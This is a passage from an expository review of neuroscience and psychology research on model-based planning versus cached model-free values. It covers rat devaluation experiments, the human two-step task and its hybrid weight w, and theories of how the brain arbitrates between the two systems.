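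On this reading, a lesion that disabled the caching system would leave the planner with no competitor, and the rat should adjust its pressing to its new hunger without tasting the pellets first. On the standard reading, the lesioned rat would still be planning with an out-of-date worth for the pellets, so it would still need to taste them. In 2005, Daw and colleagues predicted that it would not need to. In 2014, Dayan and Berridge discussed the idea without reporting a lesion test of it, and called the case "still open". Experiments in which lesioned rats eat a food until they are full cannot settle the question, because the rats taste the food as they eat.

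After extended training, eating a modest amount of pellets while full no longer reduced rats' pressing. This fits the standard reading better, since Daw and colleagues would expect long training to strengthen the cached value. But a follow-up experiment traced the resistance to the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, rather than to the extra lever practice. When other overtrained rats ate more pellets while full, their pressing fell again. A stored worth for pellets, built up over many meals eaten while hungry, should behave like this, whereas a cached value for pressing ought to depend on lever practice.

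The standard reading does not easily explain another of Balleine's observations. To reach the pellets, the rats had to press the lever and then open a flap over the food. Rats that had never eaten pellets while full pressed the lever often when tested full, but seldom opened the flap. If an outdated value for the pellets explains the pressing, the rats should have kept opening the flap too. Daw and colleagues' explanation for the lever and chain can also account for this difference, because the flap is nearer the food.

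Byrnes instead proposes an explanation based on timing: fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem can evaluate an expected taste according to the body's needs, but they receive a strong enough prediction only when the taste is imminent. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as it withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for pellets still had to walk to the food and open the flap. The smell of food near the flap could also explain Balleine's result, but Byrnes reports that a later, more systematic experiment again found that tasting mattered less for actions closer to the food.

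### Cues, actions and the need for salt

The salt lever was a cue, whereas rats pressed Balleine and Dickinson's levers to get food. Dayan and Berridge suggest that this difference might matter even if the rat has only one model. A rat can predict what follows a cue without estimating how reliably its own action produces the outcome. Its prediction may therefore be certain enough to control approach to the cue, even when a similar prediction about pressing a lever is too uncertain to control pressing.

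Drugs that block dopamine also separate a cue's effect on motivation from learning what a food is worth. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) gave rats flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Under the drug, a food cue no longer made the rats approach the food or press harder for it. Dayan and Berridge cite this work among several studies in which rats under such drugs still learned a food's new worth by tasting it.

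Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever for either water or a sodium solution. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats trained with sodium pressed more, although the lever no longer delivered anything. These rats seem to have changed a trained action without tasting the solution again, but Robinson and Berridge point out that a lever paired with salt is also a cue for salt. They also cite other experiments in which salt-deprived rats failed to take actions that would have earned them salt.

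Salt may be an unusual case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that tasting salt normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks of activity than sugar did. The researchers knew of no other food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on the state of its body. Byrnes adds that a severe shortage can be fatal, so an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die before it could use what it learned.

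Cues for ordinary food can also lose value quickly, which weakens the idea that only salt cues can change so fast. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, fed rats until they were full and found that a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, without any new pairings of the cue with food. But these rats could have learned during the meal that the food was worth less, an opportunity the rats in the salt experiment never had.

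## People choosing in a two-stage task

A devaluation test gives only one clean measurement per subject, because the subject soon starts to learn from the test itself. Researchers who want hundreds of measurements from one person, often during a brain scan, have mostly used a gambling game called the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*.

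On each trial, the player makes two choices. The first is between options A and B, and it leads to one of two second-stage screens, pink or blue. A leads to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30% of the time, while B does the reverse, and these probabilities stay fixed. Each screen offers two more options, and the one the player picks either wins money or doesn't. Each of these four second-stage options has its own chance of paying out, which drifts at random between 25% and 75%, so the player always has something to learn.

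Seventeen people each played 201 trials, with two seconds for every choice. The experimenters told them beforehand that the payout chances would change, that the transitions would not, and that each first option led mainly to one screen, but not which screen. Everyone also had 50 practice trials.

### A win after a rare transition

Suppose a win counts as 1 and all four second-stage options have a value of 0.5, so A and B are also worth 0.5. The player picks A, lands on blue by a rare transition, chooses an option there and wins.

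A simple model-free learner credits the win to both of its choices. With a step size of 0.5, the cached value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and B stays at 0.5, so the learner will probably pick A again. The update doesn't take into account that A seldom leads to blue.

A planner raises the value of the winning blue option to 0.75 and then works out the first choice from the transition probabilities:

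A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner should switch to B, because B usually leads to blue. A loss after a rare transition is a reason to stay with A, because it makes blue look worse, if anything.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
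| Common transition, loss | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, loss | Switch | Repeat |

The 17 players' choices combined the patterns in the two columns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Individually, 14 players showed a clear effect of winning, 10 showed a clear effect of the transition on how they responded to a win, and seven showed both. Players also tended to repeat their first choice whatever had happened.

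### The weight w

To estimate how much each person planned, Daw and colleagues fitted a model that runs both kinds of valuation side by side and mixes the results:

Q(a) = w Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) Q_MF(a)

Q_MB(a) is the value that a planner would compute for first option a, and Q_MF(a) is the option's cached value. The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a purely model-free player. The player is more likely, but not certain, to choose the option with the higher mixed value.

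The cached values in this model also depend on λ, which sets how much the surprise at the second stage immediately changes the value of the first choice. Kool and colleagues (2017) describe two updates. On arriving at the second stage, the learner moves the value of A towards the stored value of the option it picks there. After the win or loss, it adjusts A again, in proportion to λ times the new error. In the worked trial, the first adjustment is zero because both values are 0.5. The second takes A to 0.75 if λ is 1 and leaves it at 0.5 if λ is 0. When λ is 0, the win can affect A only on a later trip to blue, much as rewards in the maze took several trips to affect values at the start. The median λ among the players was 0.57, which would put A at 0.64.

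The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59. Across the group, the mixture fitted better than either planning or cached values alone. The evidence was weaker for individual players. Adding planning to the model-free learner significantly improved the fit for only five of the 17, while adding cached values to the planner improved it for 14.

The equation combines both values in every choice, so a w of 0.39 doesn't mean that people plan on 39% of trials. In the worked trial (with λ at 1), a player with w at 0.39 gives A a mixed value of 0.68 and B 0.57, and so favours A, the model-free choice. B has the higher mixed value only if w is above about 0.71. The threshold is this high because the win creates a gap of 0.25 between the cached values but only 0.1 between the planned ones, which are closer because either first option can lead to either screen.

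### A prediction error that reflects planning

The players made their choices in a scanner that measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. In the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, this signal usually rises and falls with the reward prediction error. If the error only trains cached values, it should depend on those values alone, even in a person whose choices show planning.

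Daw and colleagues calculated the prediction errors that cached and planned values would each produce. A mixture of the two fit the striatal signal better than the cached errors alone. People whose choices were more model-based (a higher w) also tended to have a more model-based signal, although this relation explained only about 28% of the variation between the 17 people. A separate analysis of activity at the start of each trial found no significant effect of planning across the group, but the effect was again larger in people who planned more.

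A planner learns transitions and immediate rewards rather than total future reward, so it has no obvious use for such an error. The researchers therefore suggest that planned predictions may help to train the cached values. A cached value could then hold the result of earlier planning, and the person could act on it without planning again. In that case, "model-free" would describe how someone retrieves a value, but not how they learned it. However, the blood-oxygen signal in the striatum also reflects input from the cortex, so the model-based part of the signal may not come from dopamine.

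### An inference from one trial to the next

Daw and colleagues present the two-step task as an extension of the devaluation test, because each win or loss changes what a second-stage option is worth. In a devaluation test, the learner experiences the change without making the first choice, so the cached value of that choice stays the same. But in the two-step task, the player sees every win or loss right after making a first choice, so both valuation systems can learn from every trial.

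The experimenter has to infer planning from whether the player next repeats their first-stage choice or switches. This inference is sound only if planning is the only thing that would make a player respond differently to a win after a rare transition than to a win after a common one.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulated players to show that strategies other than planning can produce choices that look like planning. They first checked whether planning wins more often. In the original task, a planner and a simple model-free player, each with its best settings, both won on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choice, so a player has little reason to make the effort to plan.

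They then simulated a reduced task suited to animals. Common transitions occur 80% of the time, and each second-stage screen has one option. The chances of winning are 80% on one screen and 20% on the other, and they swap from time to time. Planning now raises the win rate, to 65% of trials from 59% without it. But even the choices of the simple model-free player, which ignores transitions, seem to take them into account.

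This happens because the player's preferences are usually strongest when they are right. A right choice tends to win after a common transition and lose after a rare one. Wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones therefore come disproportionately from trials on which the player already had a strong preference, and that preference carries over to the next trial. The false sign of planning disappeared when the analysis included a term for whether the choice had been right. In the original task, the distortion was so small that Akam and colleagues did not think it affected the existing human results. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) likewise found that modest changes to the design could make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern usually credited to planning.

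### Habits that pass for plans

Another problem remains after that correction. Wins on blue are more common when blue is the better screen, so where the last win occurred is a clue to which option to choose next. One of Akam's simulated players used this as a cue. It learned eight cached values, one for each of the two first options after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous trial (a win or a loss, on pink or on blue). It settled on a fixed rule of choosing B after a win on blue or a loss on pink, and A otherwise.

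This player never looks ahead, but in the worked trial it picks B, as the planner does. Its values don't go out of date when the better screen changes, because the rule stays correct. They would go out of date if the experimenter swapped the transitions so that A led mostly to blue.

A second simulated player estimated which screen was currently giving better rewards and always made the same first choice for a given estimate. It earned about as much as the planner in the reduced task, and its choices looked much like the planner's even when the researchers traced the effects of a win over several later trials. The player with the eight cached values was easier to distinguish from the planner because it responded only to the previous trial.

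Akam and colleagues could tell all these simulated players apart by fitting each strategy to their choices and seeing which fitted best. This works only if the right strategy is among those fitted. An analyst who fits only planning, cached values and a mixture of the two will still put a player who uses a clever rule somewhere on the scale from 0 to 1.

They were mainly concerned about animals, which may train for long enough to discover such rules. Human players usually learn the structure from instructions before they start. The eight-value rule also imitates planning only weakly in the original task, because a win on blue is little evidence of which first option is better. A player that estimates which screen is better still looks very much like a planner in that task.

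### Players who have misunderstood the game

Conversely, a planner with the wrong model can look partly model-free. Suppose a player wrongly believes that the transitions change during the game. After A leads to blue, they conclude that A now goes to blue nine times in ten, but they don't change their estimate for B. In the worked trial they compute 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725 for A and still 0.675 for B, so they repeat A. Akam's simulations included a planner that kept revising its transition probabilities. When it gave the latest transition a lot of weight, the signs of planning shrank and the plain effect of winning grew.

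*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that much apparent model-free behaviour comes from players misunderstanding the task. The researchers wrote the task into a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. An early report, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes a version about magic carpets and another about spaceships, with 45 players in total. With the fuller instructions, players mainly planned their choices and showed little or no simple model-free influence.

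In simulations, the usual analysis misidentified pure planners with mistaken models as mixtures of model-free and model-based learners. The researchers also found evidence that many real players misunderstand the task in important ways. In the 2019 preprint, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, they conclude that people form many different models of a task, and that a two-way division between model-free and model-based learning is too simple to describe this behaviour.

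The result has only partly replicated. Another team repeated the experiment with 59 people, using the detailed instructions, and still found a mixture of model-free and model-based choices. They also found that small changes to the task, such as always pairing the same stimulus with the same response, could make people's choices more model-free.

### Players told nothing

A larger study instead gave people no explanation of the task. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, tested a simplified task on 204 people in Lisbon and New York, including 46 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 49 with mood or anxiety disorders. Each person played four sessions of 300 trials in a day.

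The clearest results come from 67 healthy volunteers who played with fixed transitions. In the first session, a win made them much more likely to repeat a choice, and the kind of transition did not significantly change this effect. Signs of planning grew with practice, but by the third session a model with planning fitted significantly better than a model-free one for only ten of the 67. Before the fourth session, the researchers explained the task to some of the healthy volunteers and all the patients. Planning then increased sharply, by a similar amount in the healthy and clinical groups.

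The team also tested whether these players were planning from mistaken beliefs about the task. Three models of such planners fitted worse than any of the standard models in both the first and third sessions. Other mistaken beliefs are possible, and players who have been told nothing may err differently from those who have misread instructions. Still, misunderstanding now looks like a poor general explanation for model-free choices, though it may explain many of those made by players who have read instructions and believe they know the rules.

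People can also have a model of a task without using it to choose, so being able to predict what follows an action does not show that they chose it based on that prediction. In the first session, the volunteers pressed the second-stage key about 400 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 after a rare one. They evidently expected the common screen, yet their first choices showed no significant use of that knowledge. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, report a similar gap between knowledge and choice, based on how people moved a computer mouse.

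### Models beyond the mixture

*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace the hybrid model with active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions both to obtain preferred outcomes and to reduce its uncertainty. The simulated player values A and B by looking ahead through the transition probabilities, without a cached value for either, and it gives some extra value to options it has little information about. It is also biased towards repeating its first choices.

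They combined this with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold and so predicts both the choice and how long it takes. They then fitted the combined model to data from 23 of the people who had played the magic-carpet version. By comparing model families, they estimated that the active-inference models described about 90% of these players better than a hybrid model that treated timing in the same way.

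This fits the claim that well-instructed people plan, and it suggests that some of the behaviour attributed to cached values on the basis of w was a habit of repeating choices. But the model did not capture how long people took over the first choice, the one that matters here, and the variants of active inference were hard to tell apart in simulated data. These players had also received the story instructions, so their choices were the least likely to need a model-free component to explain them. In an earlier comparison without reaction times, active inference did better than the hybrid model in two of four datasets and about equally well in the other two.

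Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, used a language model to propose the equations. Their system, DisCo, prompts the language model to write a short program that predicts a player's choices. It fits each program to data, keeps the better ones and prompts the model for variations on them, testing 200 candidates in a run. Automatic checks reject any program that uses the choice it is meant to predict or later events.

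The data came from 548 people who each completed 200 trials. The researchers set aside a fifth of the people to score the final models on the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better. A model-free learner scored about 258 and a hybrid 255. When the search started from the hybrid, the models it found averaged 221. When it started from almost nothing, they averaged 241, so the search still benefited from the knowledge psychologists had built into the hybrid.

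Adding planning to the model-free learner therefore gained about 3 points, while further changes gained about 34. This is a reason not to treat the hybrid as a complete description of what people do. It is weaker evidence against the original 2011 model, because the comparison used simplified versions. The simplified model-free learner, for example, had no term for repeating the last choice, although Daw's players had a strong tendency to do so.

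A better score also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Without the checks, the search sometimes reached much lower scores, including one of 140, and some of its programs broke the rules on what they could use. GeCCo, an earlier method that also uses a language model, produced a valid final model in three of five runs.

### Reading a fitted weight

A w clearly above 0 is good evidence that a player's first choices depended on the transitions as well as the wins, provided that the analysis has accounted for the carry-over of earlier preferences and for rules like the eight-value one. But it doesn't show when the player used the transitions. The player could look ahead at the moment of choice, or update the stored value of B right after the win on blue and look it up on the next trial, and would make the same choices either way.

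A w below 1 is weaker evidence for cached values, because mistaken beliefs about the transitions can also lower w. So can a habit of repeating choices, if the model does not account for it separately.

Differences in w between people who had the same task and instructions may still be informative. In the models that Kwon and colleagues found with their checks in place, a planning weight was consistently lower in older people and higher in people with higher IQ scores, although the correlations were small (around 0.2 for age and 0.15 for IQ). Comparing weights across studies is riskier. Even for the same 17 players in Daw's study, the median w was 0.39 when the researchers fitted everyone separately, but the mean was 0.51 when they gave everyone the same settings except for w.

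The weight w isn't a fixed trait either. An explanation between two sessions can change how much a person plans, and Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, found that people also plan more or less depending on the demands of the environment. Practice seems to matter less. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019) reports that training on the original task had little effect in 33 people. This doesn't support the idea that people shift from planning to cached values with practice, as overtrained rats are supposed to. Some of the variation in w is measurement noise. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, got more reliable estimates by fitting reaction times along with choices.

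To study stale values, it is most useful to check whether w predicts what people do when an outcome loses its value. In the two studies that de Wit and colleagues cite, model-based scores predicted this behavior but model-free scores did not.

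## How a learner decides which system to trust

The weight w in the two-step task describes how much planning contributes to a person's choices. Researchers call the process that sets this balance *arbitration*. Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the brain relies on whichever valuation system is likely to be more accurate, and they tested the idea on a simulated rat. Later theories also account for the time or effort that planning requires.

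### The more certain system supplies the value

The simulated rat earns food only if it presses a lever and then enters the food magazine. Rewards are 1 or 0, so the value of an action is the probability that food will eventually follow it. Each system keeps a probability distribution over this value instead of a single number. The mean is the system's best estimate, and the variance measures its uncertainty.

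Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true probability. If food follows an action half the time, a system with enough experience will estimate that probability with a variance close to zero, even though the next outcome remains unpredictable.

The rat applies one rule to each action separately:

Q(s, a) = the mean of the planned value, if the planned value has the smaller variance

Q(s, a) = the mean of the cached value, otherwise

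It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how strongly it favours the higher value.

Both systems start equally uncertain, but the planning system's uncertainty falls faster because it makes fuller use of each observation, as in the maze. Early in training, the caching system learns the value of pressing from another cached value that is still unreliable.

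Uncertainty never falls to zero in either system. Because the task may change, both give old observations less and less weight, so their estimates always depend on a limited amount of recent experience. The planning system also searches only some of the branches, which causes errors that training can't remove. In the simulation, each step of search adds some noise to represent these errors, while looking up a cached value adds none.

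This example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. Suppose each step of search adds 6 units of variance, and evaluating the lever takes two steps and the magazine one. Suppose also that limited experience always leaves the cached value with 2.8 times as much variance as the planned value.

| Action and training | Variance of planned value (experience + search) | Variance of cached value | System in control |
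|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, short training | 20 + 12 = 32 | 56 | Planning |
| Lever, long training | 5 + 12 = 17 | 14 | Caching |
| Magazine, long training | 5 + 6 = 11 | 14 | Planning |
| Lever, long training, two actions for two foods | 10 + 12 = 22 | 28 | Planning |

Long training reduces the variance from limited experience but not the variance from search, so the cached value eventually controls lever pressing. The magazine is one step nearer the food, so the planner keeps control of responses to it. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the planner's better use of experience still outweighs the variance from its search.

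The simulations produced the same pattern. In every version, planning gave the more certain value estimates early on. With one lever and one food, caching took over control of lever pressing, and the simulated rat then pressed as much after devaluation as before. Planning kept control of magazine entry, which fell after devaluation. These results are averages over 250 runs. When a lever and a chain earned different foods, planning kept control of lever pressing as well, based on 1,000 runs.

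Daw and colleagues' model matches the general pattern of the main devaluation findings in rats, but they did not try to reproduce actual response rates. The switch to habit also depends on how much noise they assumed in the planner's search. If the planner could search without error, there would be no reason to switch control of lever pressing to the habit system.

The theory makes predictions beyond the findings it was built on. Unexpected changes to a task should favour planning, because they leave the learner with less relevant experience. Caching should do relatively well in tasks where one state can lead at random to many others, while planning should do relatively well where many states lead to one.

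### Planning when there is time

In this simulation, both systems value every action before the rat compares their variances, so relying on a cached value saves no time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray object in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) that choices get faster with practice. Rats often pause at a maze junction and look along each path before choosing, but they do this less after long training. In the 2011 model, the learner consults its cached distributions first and plans only if a better answer is likely to be worth the delay.

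A better answer is worth something only if it changes the choice. Call the cached means of the best and second-best actions Q₁ and Q₂. In the formula as *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition* writes it out, the gain from discovering that an action is really worth x is

G(x) = Q₂ − x, if the action looked best and x is below Q₂

G(x) = x − Q₁, if the action did not look best and x is above Q₁

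G(x) = 0, otherwise

Averaging G over the cached distribution for the action gives the *value of perfect information*, or VPI. The cost of planning is the reward the learner could have earned in the meantime, which is the time τ that planning takes multiplied by R̄, the recent average reward per unit of time. The learner plans if

VPI > R̄τ

Suppose early in the maze training Left has a cached mean of 5 and Right has a mean of 4, and Left is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. If Left is worth 2, the learner gains 2 by switching to Right. If it is worth 8, the learner turns Left as it would have without planning, and gains nothing. The value of perfect information (VPI) is the average of these gains, which is 1, so a learner that needs one second to plan should do so unless it usually earns more than 1 per second. Later, Left has a mean of 10 and could be worth 9 or 11. Both are better than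 Right, so the VPI is 0 and the learner should act without planning.

Keramati and colleagues simulated a rat that trained for either 40 or 240 trials before its food was devalued by being made unpleasant. After 40 trials, the rat was still planning, and it stopped favouring the lever at once. In the longer training, it stopped planning after about 100 trials, so the devaluation had no immediate effect. During the test without food, its average reward fell and the cached values of its actions moved closer together. These changes made planning worthwhile again, and the rat adjusted to the devaluation only after it resumed planning.

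The two theories make different predictions about overtrained rats that can choose freely between two levers. If the levers earn equally attractive foods, both predict that the rats will keep planning, and rats in one such experiment did stay sensitive to devaluation. If one food is much better, Keramati's theory predicts that the rats will become habitual, because they no longer need precise values to choose. Daw's theory still predicts planning, because its rule does not depend on how far apart the values are. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment with unequal foods.

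Reaction times give their account some support. In an experiment by Pessiglione and others, people learned when to respond to each of two pictures, and the rule then reversed without warning. People took longer to start responding while they were working out the rule, both at first and after the reversal, and became faster once they had found it. The movement itself took the same time throughout, so general hesitancy is an unlikely explanation. In the model, people plan while searching for the rule and then rely on cached values.

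The proposal about dopamine has less support. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward. If so, raising dopamine should make people expect to lose more reward by delaying, and they should plan less. But Kool and colleagues cite experiments in which raising dopamine made people plan more in the two-step task.

### Judging each system by its errors

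Keeping a full distribution of possible values for every action takes a lot of computation. In *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed that people instead estimate how reliable each system is from its recent prediction errors.

For the model-free system, these are the reward prediction errors that also train cached values. The planning system has *state prediction errors*, which measure how unexpected the latest transition was. If the model gave a transition a probability of 0.9 and it happens, the error is 0.1. If the rare alternative happens, the error is 0.9. A learner can track the typical size e of either kind of error with a running average:

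e ← e + η(|δ| − e)

Here δ is the latest error and η is a step size. Large recent errors mean low reliability.

A later paper from the same group, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, describes how reliability sets the balance. The weight on planning, P_MB, plays the same role as w but changes from trial to trial. Each trial moves some of the weight in both directions:

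change in P_MB = a(1 − P_MB) − bP_MB

The rate a, at which control shifts towards planning, rises when cached values have been predicting badly, and the rate b, at which it shifts towards cached values, rises when the model has been predicting badly. If a stays at 0.3 and b at 0.1, P_MB settles at 0.75. Kool and colleagues point out that Lee's version also has a constant bias towards the model-free system, to account for the effort of planning, and that it measures how reliable each system is as a whole instead of action by action.

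In brain scans, Lee and colleagues found activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, that tracked how reliable each system was and how the two compared. When the model put more weight on planning, these areas were less strongly connected with areas involved in model-free valuation. Arbitration may therefore work by holding back the model-free system. The scan evidence is only correlational, but researchers have since shifted people's choices toward either system by electrically stimulating part of the left prefrontal region.

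That region may arbitrate between social and individual learning as well as between planning and caching. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, activity in an overlapping area on the right side tracked how people weighed what they learned from others against what they learned for themselves.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the complexity of a task, as well as reliability, affects which system a learner trusts. Twenty-four people, 22 of them in a scanner, made two choices in a row to win a silver, red or blue token. At the start of each trial the screen showed how much each token was worth, so the best token to aim for kept changing. In some blocks an action had its usual result 90% of the time, and in others its two possible results were equally likely. The second choice offered either two or four options.

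The researchers expected people to plan less when they had more options to consider. Instead, people planned more, unless the transitions were also unpredictable, in which case they fell back on model-free choices. Reliability alone does not explain this interaction. Besides low reliability, people may have given up planning in the hardest condition because it was less useful. With 50/50 transitions, even a perfect plan reaches its intended state only half the time.

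### Whether planning is worth the effort

Kool and colleagues argue that people weigh the extra reward they get from planning against the mental effort it takes. Planning seems to use mental resources that are in limited supply. When people had to hold two numbers in mind during some trials of the two-step task, their choices on those trials showed almost no sign of planning. People also tend to avoid tasks that demand a lot of mental control unless they are paid enough.

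On this account, a person plans if

k(R_MB − R_MF) > c

where R_MB and R_MF are the average rewards that planning and model-free choice earn in this task, c is the cost of effort, and k is the size of the stakes. If planning usually earns 0.2 points more per trial and costs the equivalent of 0.5, it is not worth the effort at normal stakes. It becomes worthwhile if the stakes are five times as high, because the advantage is then 1 point. But if planning earns nothing extra, raising the stakes makes no difference.

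The original two-step task is close to that last case, as simulations by Akam and colleagues suggested. Among 197 people, those who planned more did not reliably earn more (the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.10). The rewards change slowly and each win or loss carries little information, so a planner rarely knows which second-stage option is best. The first choice also has limited influence on what a player earns.

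Kool's group therefore designed a version in which planning earns more points. Each trial begins on one of two starting screens. Each starting screen offers two options, which always lead to different second-stage screens, where the player receives a number of points that drifts over time. Both starting screens lead to the same pair of second-stage screens, so a planner can use what it learned from one when it begins on the other. A model-free learner has to learn the values for each starting screen separately. Among 184 people, planning now correlated with earnings at 0.55. People also planned more than in the original task, although some of the rewards were now negative, and a dislike of losses might have made them more careful.

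The experiments in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) distinguished between these explanations. At the start of each trial, players saw a cue showing whether the points would count as normal or be multiplied by five. People planned more when the stakes were high in the new task, but the stakes made no difference to how much they planned in the original task. People were therefore not simply trying harder whenever more money was available, and seemed to have some idea of whether planning would help.

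The theories of Daw and Lee do not predict this result, because multiplying the rewards by five makes neither system more accurate. Kool and colleagues think that Keramati's theory can't easily explain it either, but the theory may be able to explain the result in the new task. If the cached values reflected the higher stakes, the VPI would grow fivefold while the average reward from earlier trials stayed the same, so the learner should plan more. The original task is a bigger problem for Keramati's theory, which assumes that planning always gives the right answer and so should predict more planning there too.

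If effort influences arbitration, a learner may favour the easier strategy even when arbitration is working normally. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, published in 2025, describes a possible example in monkeys that could learn either which picture or which action was rewarded. Monkeys with lesions of the ventral striatum relied more on the action-based strategy and responded faster, perhaps because choosing by picture takes more effort. Changing one parameter of the researchers' model explained this bias without any damage to arbitration. Both strategies could use cached values, however, so the study does not test planning against habit.

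### Confidence that outlasts a change

In Daw's account, an overtrained rat presses a lever for devalued food even though its planning system correctly assigns the press a low value. Arbitration selects the outdated cached value instead because its variance is low after many presses that led to good food. Nothing the rat experiences away from the lever raises that variance.

The same thing happens in the maze after box X drops from 10 to 1. Suppose the cached value of Left is 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the planned value is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The rule chooses 10 because it compares only the variances. It ignores the gap of 9, which is far too large for these uncertainties to explain and means that at least one system must have missed something. A learner could check for such disagreements, but it would have to plan before every choice and lose the main advantage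 of caching.

Daw's systems allow for change in the world, so their variances never reach zero. This accounts for the usual rate of change, but it does not indicate when a particular change has just happened.

Keramati's learner makes the same mistake with less computation, because it never computes the planned value. It calculates the value of perfect information (VPI) from its cached distributions, and after long training those for Left and Right hardly overlap. The VPI stays the same even if the planning system has learned about the new reward, perhaps from a spoken instruction. In simulations of the reversal experiment, the learner needed several trials of direct experience under the new rule before its confidence fell and it started planning again.

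Lee's rule also has this problem, even though it judges the model-free system as a whole. When the learner first finds the new reward in box X, its large reward prediction error should lower its trust in every cached value, including the one for Left. But the experimenter keeps the learner in that part of the maze until it has fully learned the new reward. By then its prediction errors have shrunk and its trust in the model-free system has recovered, but the cached value of Left is still 10. A learner that went back to the start after finding the new reward only once would be more likely to plan.

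A learner sometimes has to plan to find out whether planning is needed. Kool and colleagues call this the problem of infinite regress. If arbitration is meant to avoid unnecessary thinking, it defeats the purpose to run a demanding calculation of how useful thinking would be. Keramati and colleagues reply that the value of perfect information (VPI) has a short formula and takes much less time than a search. The formula is quick because it leaves out everything the planning system knows, which can include the fact that something has changed.

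Kool and colleagues suggest that people instead learn how worthwhile each system has been in a task, much as a model-free learner learns the value of an action. Looking up these *controller values* takes little computation, but they are cached values too. Someone who has found that planning isn't worthwhile in a task will assign it a low value there. If the task changes so that planning would help, that value is out of date, and the person may not plan often enough to correct it.

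### Searches that end in cached values

A learner doesn't have to choose between a full search and none. It can search a few steps ahead and use a cached value for everything beyond them. If it searches k steps, its estimate is

Q(s, a) ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards that the model predicts along the way and V(sₖ) is the cached value of the state where the search stops. Daw and colleagues suggested that a learner could compare uncertainties at each step to decide whether to search further.

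In the maze, one step of search is enough to pass the revaluation test. The learner has already lowered the cached value of room A to 1, so it computes 0 + 1 for Left and 0 + 4 for Right. If the experimenter had instead only let it look into box X through a window, its model would contain the new reward, but the cached value of room A would still be 10, so a one-step search would favour Left. The learner would have to search two steps to reach the new reward and correctly favour Right.

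A learner could combine the two systems by planning a short way ahead and using cached values for what lies beyond. Kool and colleagues describe a 2016 test of this idea by Keramati and others, who added a third stage to the two-step task. People's choices took account of the transitions to the second stage, as planning requires, but looked model-free with respect to the third. Under time pressure, they looked model-free with respect to both. Combining the systems this way would produce these results if people plan less far ahead when they have less time.

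Animals may also combine the systems when they learn a new action. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in which animals learned to perform an action that produced a cue that had once signalled food, even though the food had since been devalued. The new action had no cached value. The animals may have predicted that the action would produce the cue and then used the cue's outdated cached value.

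People may even use cached values to choose their goals. In an experiment by Cushman and Morris, described by Kool and colleagues, some options usually led to a blue screen and others to a red one, but any option occasionally led to a green screen instead. When people chose an option that usually led to blue but landed on green and won, they became more likely to choose a different option that also usually led to blue. The win on green was no evidence that blue was valuable, but the players seem to have credited it to their goal of reaching blue and then planned how to get there. A person who does this can plan well and still fail because the goal's cached value is wrong.

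Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, consider a planner whose memory is too small to hold a complete model. Their simulated learner can store only a limited number of transition probabilities. It plans where it has them and uses cached values elsewhere:

Q_MB(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV_MB(s′)], if it has stored any transitions for that action

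Q_MB(s, a) = Q_MF(s, a), if it has stored none

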